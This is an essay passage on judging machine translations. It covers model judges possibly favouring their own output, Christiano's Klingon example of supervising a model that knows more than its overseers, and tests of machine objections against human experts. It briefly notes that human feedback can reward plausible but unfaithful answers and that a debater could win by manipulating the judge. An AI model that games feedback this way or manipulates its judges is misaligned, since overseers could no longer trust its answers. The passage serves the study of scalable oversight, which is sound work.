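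### Whether model judges favour their own translations

A language model that judges translations may favour its own because it uses the same knowledge in both tasks. If it treats "consideración" as the right legal term, it will use the word when translating and accept it when judging. It might also simply prefer its own style. Either way, a high score for its own translation would not be independent evidence of quality.

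The Tencent data contain a possible example. TransRubric scores translation systems by averaging the verdicts of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the systems they judged. When it reasoned before answering, it came first with an average of 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the same translations with a different prompt, DeepSeek came fourth among the reasoning systems.

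That pattern would fit self-preference, but other results in the same data don't. Without reasoning, DeepSeek scored well below several other systems on TransRubric. Qwen3.8-Max, from the same family as the second judge, came fifth among the reasoning systems under both methods. On the WMT26 texts, GPT-OSS-120B ranked the related model GPT-6.1-Sol below both DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-Max. The two methods also use different prompts, so even DeepSeek's fall from first to fourth might have nothing to do with the choice of judge.

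A clean test for self-preference would have two models translate the same texts, then have both models and a panel of people score all the translations without knowing who wrote them. If people scored the two sets equally but each model scored its own set three points higher, that would be good evidence of self-preference. If both models preferred the same set, they might share a bias against the other set, but neither would be favouring itself. The test still uses people as its standard, so it could miss a case where a model was right to prefer its own work.

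### A language that nobody can check

All of these comparisons rely on people who can read both languages. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a case where no such people exist. We have a lot of English text and a lot of text in Klingon, the language of a warrior species in *Star Trek*, but no translations between them. A model trained on a mixture of the two becomes fluent in each, so in some sense it probably has the knowledge needed to translate. Christiano asks how we could train it to do its best to tell us what a Klingon sentence means.

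Human feedback gives no useful signal here. If the model offers "great success" and "minor success" as translations of the Klingon word "qapla", an English speaker can judge only which sounds better. Training on such choices would reward plausible English, whether or not it matched the meaning of the Klingon. The museum visitors who knew no Spanish couldn't judge accuracy either, but someone else could read Spanish and check the answer.

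Another proposal for supervising machines that know more than we do is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person chooses the winner. Its proponents hope the models will break their disagreement into smaller questions that the person can settle. Christiano argues that this doesn't easily work for "qapla". The debaters can quote sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, and to interpret it they must first agree on what its other words mean.

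The evidence may be strong only in total. Suppose each of 100 independent sentences is 1.05 times as likely if "qapla" means great success as if it means minor success. Together they favour great success by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 to one. A judge who looks at only three of them gets odds of about 1.16 to one. The model may also be unable to list the sentences, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't recall every conversation that shaped their sense of a word.

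Christiano tentatively proposes training a helper that explains Klingon to a person, who then tries to predict the next word of real Klingon texts. Good explanations should improve the predictions, which can be checked against the texts. But the helper could also improve them by passing on its own guesses about the next word without explaining anything. The method therefore needs a rule about which kinds of helper to favour, and Christiano had no reliable general way of writing one. He thought a crude rule might do for Klingon, such as requiring the helper mostly to explain what terms mean.

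Readers of Christiano's proposal suggested alternatives. In one, each debater writes a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and the judge picks a random passage and decides which dictionary makes more sense of it, which avoids arguing over one word at a time. Christiano replied that this scheme was close to his helper, and that fixing the remaining differences would lead back to his proposal. A debater could also win by manipulating the judge.

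Another suggestion, from a reader, was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed the Klingon phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano objected that a clever model would predict what human researchers would conclude, which might be wrong and wouldn't extend what people can do. The reader agreed, but hoped to extend human ability in steps, by adding each round of newly possible translations to the training text and asking again. That could work if the early translations were good, but otherwise the model would learn from their mistakes in later rounds.

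A single bilingual Klingon could settle whether "qapla" means great or minor success, but "guagua" already has millions of qualified judges, and one more Cuban or Chilean would only add another vote. A machine that knew everything about Spanish could tell a bus company how people in both countries use the word, but that knowledge wouldn't determine which readers the translation should serve.

### Evidence that could overrule the experts

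A machine could be right where qualified experts are wrong, and the experts could discover this by looking again. *Beyond Prompts* includes a small trial of this on 600 further translations. Professionals first marked errors unaided, then revised their marks after reading the three-model ORBIT's reports. The average number of errors they marked per translation rose from 5.60 to 7.04, and the average accuracy score they gave fell from 76.6 to 72.3. They didn't simply copy ORBIT, which had marked an average of 8.09 errors and given an average accuracy score of 60.2.

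ORBIT may have found errors that the professionals recognised once they saw them, or the reports may have made the professionals fussier. The paper explicitly reports a measure of revision, not correctness. A second group of professionals, who saw the reports before marking anything, marked only 6.00 errors per translation, so the effect may depend heavily on the procedure or the people.

An experimenter could separate persuasion from deference by planting false objections among the machine's real ones. If professionals accepted 60 per cent of the real objections and 10 per cent of the planted ones, their agreement would be good evidence that many of the real ones were right. If they accepted 60 per cent of both, their agreement would be very weak evidence. The planted objections would have to be as well written as the real ones, and the professionals shouldn't know the source of any objection.

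Experts may also share a mistake that review would not reveal. Then the evidence has to come from how people use and understand the language. Suppose translators think Chileans will understand that "La guagua viene con retraso" on a bus stop sign means the bus is late, because the setting makes the meaning clear. A program predicts that a third will think a baby is late. A researcher can record both predictions, show the sign to 200 Chileans and ask each of them what is late.

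One such success could be luck, so the researcher should collect many cases where the program and the translators make opposite predictions. Cases where they agree can't show which is better. If the program is right in 65 of 100 independent disputes, there is reason to trust it over those translators on similar questions, because tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

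The behaviour to measure depends on the question. For a medical leaflet, the researcher could check whether patients take the right dose. For a contract, a program might predict how courts will apply a clause, but collecting enough rulings could take years. Where readers can't read the source, someone who can must still supply the right answers, as in the museum experiment.
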